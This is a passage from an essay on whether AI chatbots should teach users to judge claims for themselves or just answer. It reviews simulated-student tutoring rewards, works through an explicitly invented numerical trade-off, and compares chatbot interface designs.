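Other researchers avoid the wait by using simulated students. David Dinucu-Jianu, Jakub Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to tutor another model that played a student. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times, and its success rate became the tutor's reward. Other models judged whether the tutor had taught well and penalised it for giving away the answer. By changing the size of the penalty, the researchers could choose how much of the student's success to give up for better teaching. Alexander Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) instead used a model that predicts whether a student will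 answer the next question correctly. They trained their tutor to prefer replies that scored well on this prediction and on a checklist of good teaching.

Neither reward measures transfer. In the first method, the student tries the same problem again, and in the second, the next answer comes within the same conversation. A tutor for evaluation skill would have to be rewarded for how well the student evaluates a different claim after a delay. Simulated students are a poor substitute for people in that delayed test, because a language model doesn't forget, get bored or choose to do something else between sessions.

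Even a delayed test can reward the wrong thing. If S measured plain accuracy instead of discernment, a chatbot could raise its users' scores on a test of mostly false claims just by making them suspicious. A chatbot might also learn to teach the particular rules the test covers, as schools sometimes do.

Developers could realistically use simulated learners to find promising ways of teaching, then try a few of them with real users and test how well those users evaluate new claims some weeks later. Large companies have enough users to compare two or three designs this way, but not to judge millions of individual replies.

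### When teaching is worth its cost

How much a chatbot should teach depends on how often its users will have to judge claims without it. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that teaching lowers people's accuracy by 5 percentage points on the claims they ask about now, perhaps because some of them give up before reaching the answer. In return, it raises their accuracy by 8 points on later claims that they judge alone. It makes no difference to later claims that they judge with the AI. If there are as many later claims as current ones, and people judge a share u of them alone, teaching pays when

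8u > 5

so u has to be over 62.5%. Someone who will have a chatbot in her pocket for most later claims is better off with a quick answer. If the benefit lasts long enough to cover three times as many later claims, the threshold falls to about 21%.

This treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose a person asks about 100 claims now and meets another 100 later, but judges only ten of the later ones alone. Teaching her means five fewer correct judgements now and only 0.8 more later. Now suppose one of those ten is a serious claim, such as a clinic's promise that she can safely stop taking her medicine, and a mistake about it is w times as bad as an ordinary one. The gain becomes 0.08(9 + w), which exceeds the loss if w is more than about 54. A mistake that puts someone in hospital could easily be 54 times as bad as buying a useless drink.

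High stakes don't always favour teaching, however. If one of the 100 claims she asks about now is just as serious, teaching could lead her to get that one wrong, so w would have to exceed 141. If serious claims are equally common among the claims she asks about now and those she later judges alone, the threshold is again 62.5%. Rare, serious claims strengthen the case for teaching only if people are especially likely to face them alone. That might happen in a clinic or with a salesperson, where taking out a phone feels rude, but people with a serious question and time to spare are probably more likely than usual to ask a chatbot.

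The calculation also suggests an easy improvement, which is for the chatbot to teach with the sports drink question and answer the medicine question at once. In the example, this lowers the threshold for w back to about 53, because teaching no longer has any downside on the medicine question.

Both invented figures may be too high. The loss in accuracy may be smaller than 5 points, since people using Trattner's evidence-first AI were at least as accurate as people using the answer-first one. If a chatbot gives its verdict in the end, the user mainly loses time. The gain may be much smaller than 8 points. The Althea results make a gain that large unlikely after a single session, and if the teaching doesn't carry over to claims people judge without AI, it isn't justified however many of those claims there are.

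### Comparing designs

The main designs differ in how much work they ask of the user, and each has a drawback.

| Design | What the user has to do | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-first | Read the verdict, and the reasons if she wants them | She can stop at the verdict |
| Evidence-first | Judge the evidence before seeing the verdict | It takes longer and has not yet improved later judgement |
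| Stated error rate | Decide which answers to check | One overall rate hides which answers are doubtful |
| Fading help | Do a little more of the work each time | It requires regular use and a record of her skill |
| Asking what she wants | Choose between an answer and practice | She may choose what she will later regret |

Answer-first designs are more defensible than their critics allow. They give people what they asked for, and research on worked examples suggests that a novice can learn from a good explanation if she studies it. A chatbot can make that more likely by including the deciding reason in its first sentence, for example "The trial only tested athletes, so it doesn't show whether the drink would help you." The reader then has to read the reason to get the verdict, though she may not remember it.

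It is hard to know which part of an evidence-first design matters. Trattner points out that to isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give both groups the same sources, explanations, feedback and chances to revise their answers. If the poor results so far come from people clicking at random to reach the verdict, a version that asked for a reason might do better, but it would also drive more people away.

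Stating an error rate requires the least work, and it directly helps users judge how much to trust a chatbot. But a chatbot's accuracy varies by topic. One that is right 95% of the time overall might be right about 99% of settled questions and 75% of claims about breaking news, if one question in six is about breaking news. A user who knew only the overall figure would check the settled answers too often and the news too rarely. Stating the chance of error for each answer would be more useful, if the chatbot can estimate it well. Even then, the user would learn when to check an answer but not how to check it.

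The idea of fading help comes from tutoring systems, which can follow a pupil through hundreds of exercises. Most people's questions to a chatbot are too scattered to show their progress in the same way. Someone who asks about a drink in March and a vaccine in June gives the system little basis for deciding what she can do alone, and if it withdraws help too early, she may be left with a false belief. The system would also have to keep a record of her mistakes, and many people would not want a company, particularly one that sells advertising, to have a record of how easily they are misled.

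Asking people what they want avoids most of the philosophical difficulties, but the wording and timing of the question matter. If the chatbot asks before every answer, people will soon dismiss the question without reading it, as they do with cookie notices. If it asks only once, they may forget what they agreed to. It could ask after several questions of the same kind, when the user has some idea of how often she needs this help. The default for people who don't reply will affect far more users than the choice will, so the company still has to decide what is good for them.

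For those people, the most defensible default is probably to answer first and then offer practice on a different claim. After explaining the drink trial, the chatbot could describe the trial of the reading app and ask whether it shows that the app works for adults. This withholds nothing the woman asked for, and it lets her use the rule while she still remembers it. However, she may close the window once she has her answer. A company could show the offer to a random half of its users to find out how many leave at that point and whether those who stay judge later claims any better.
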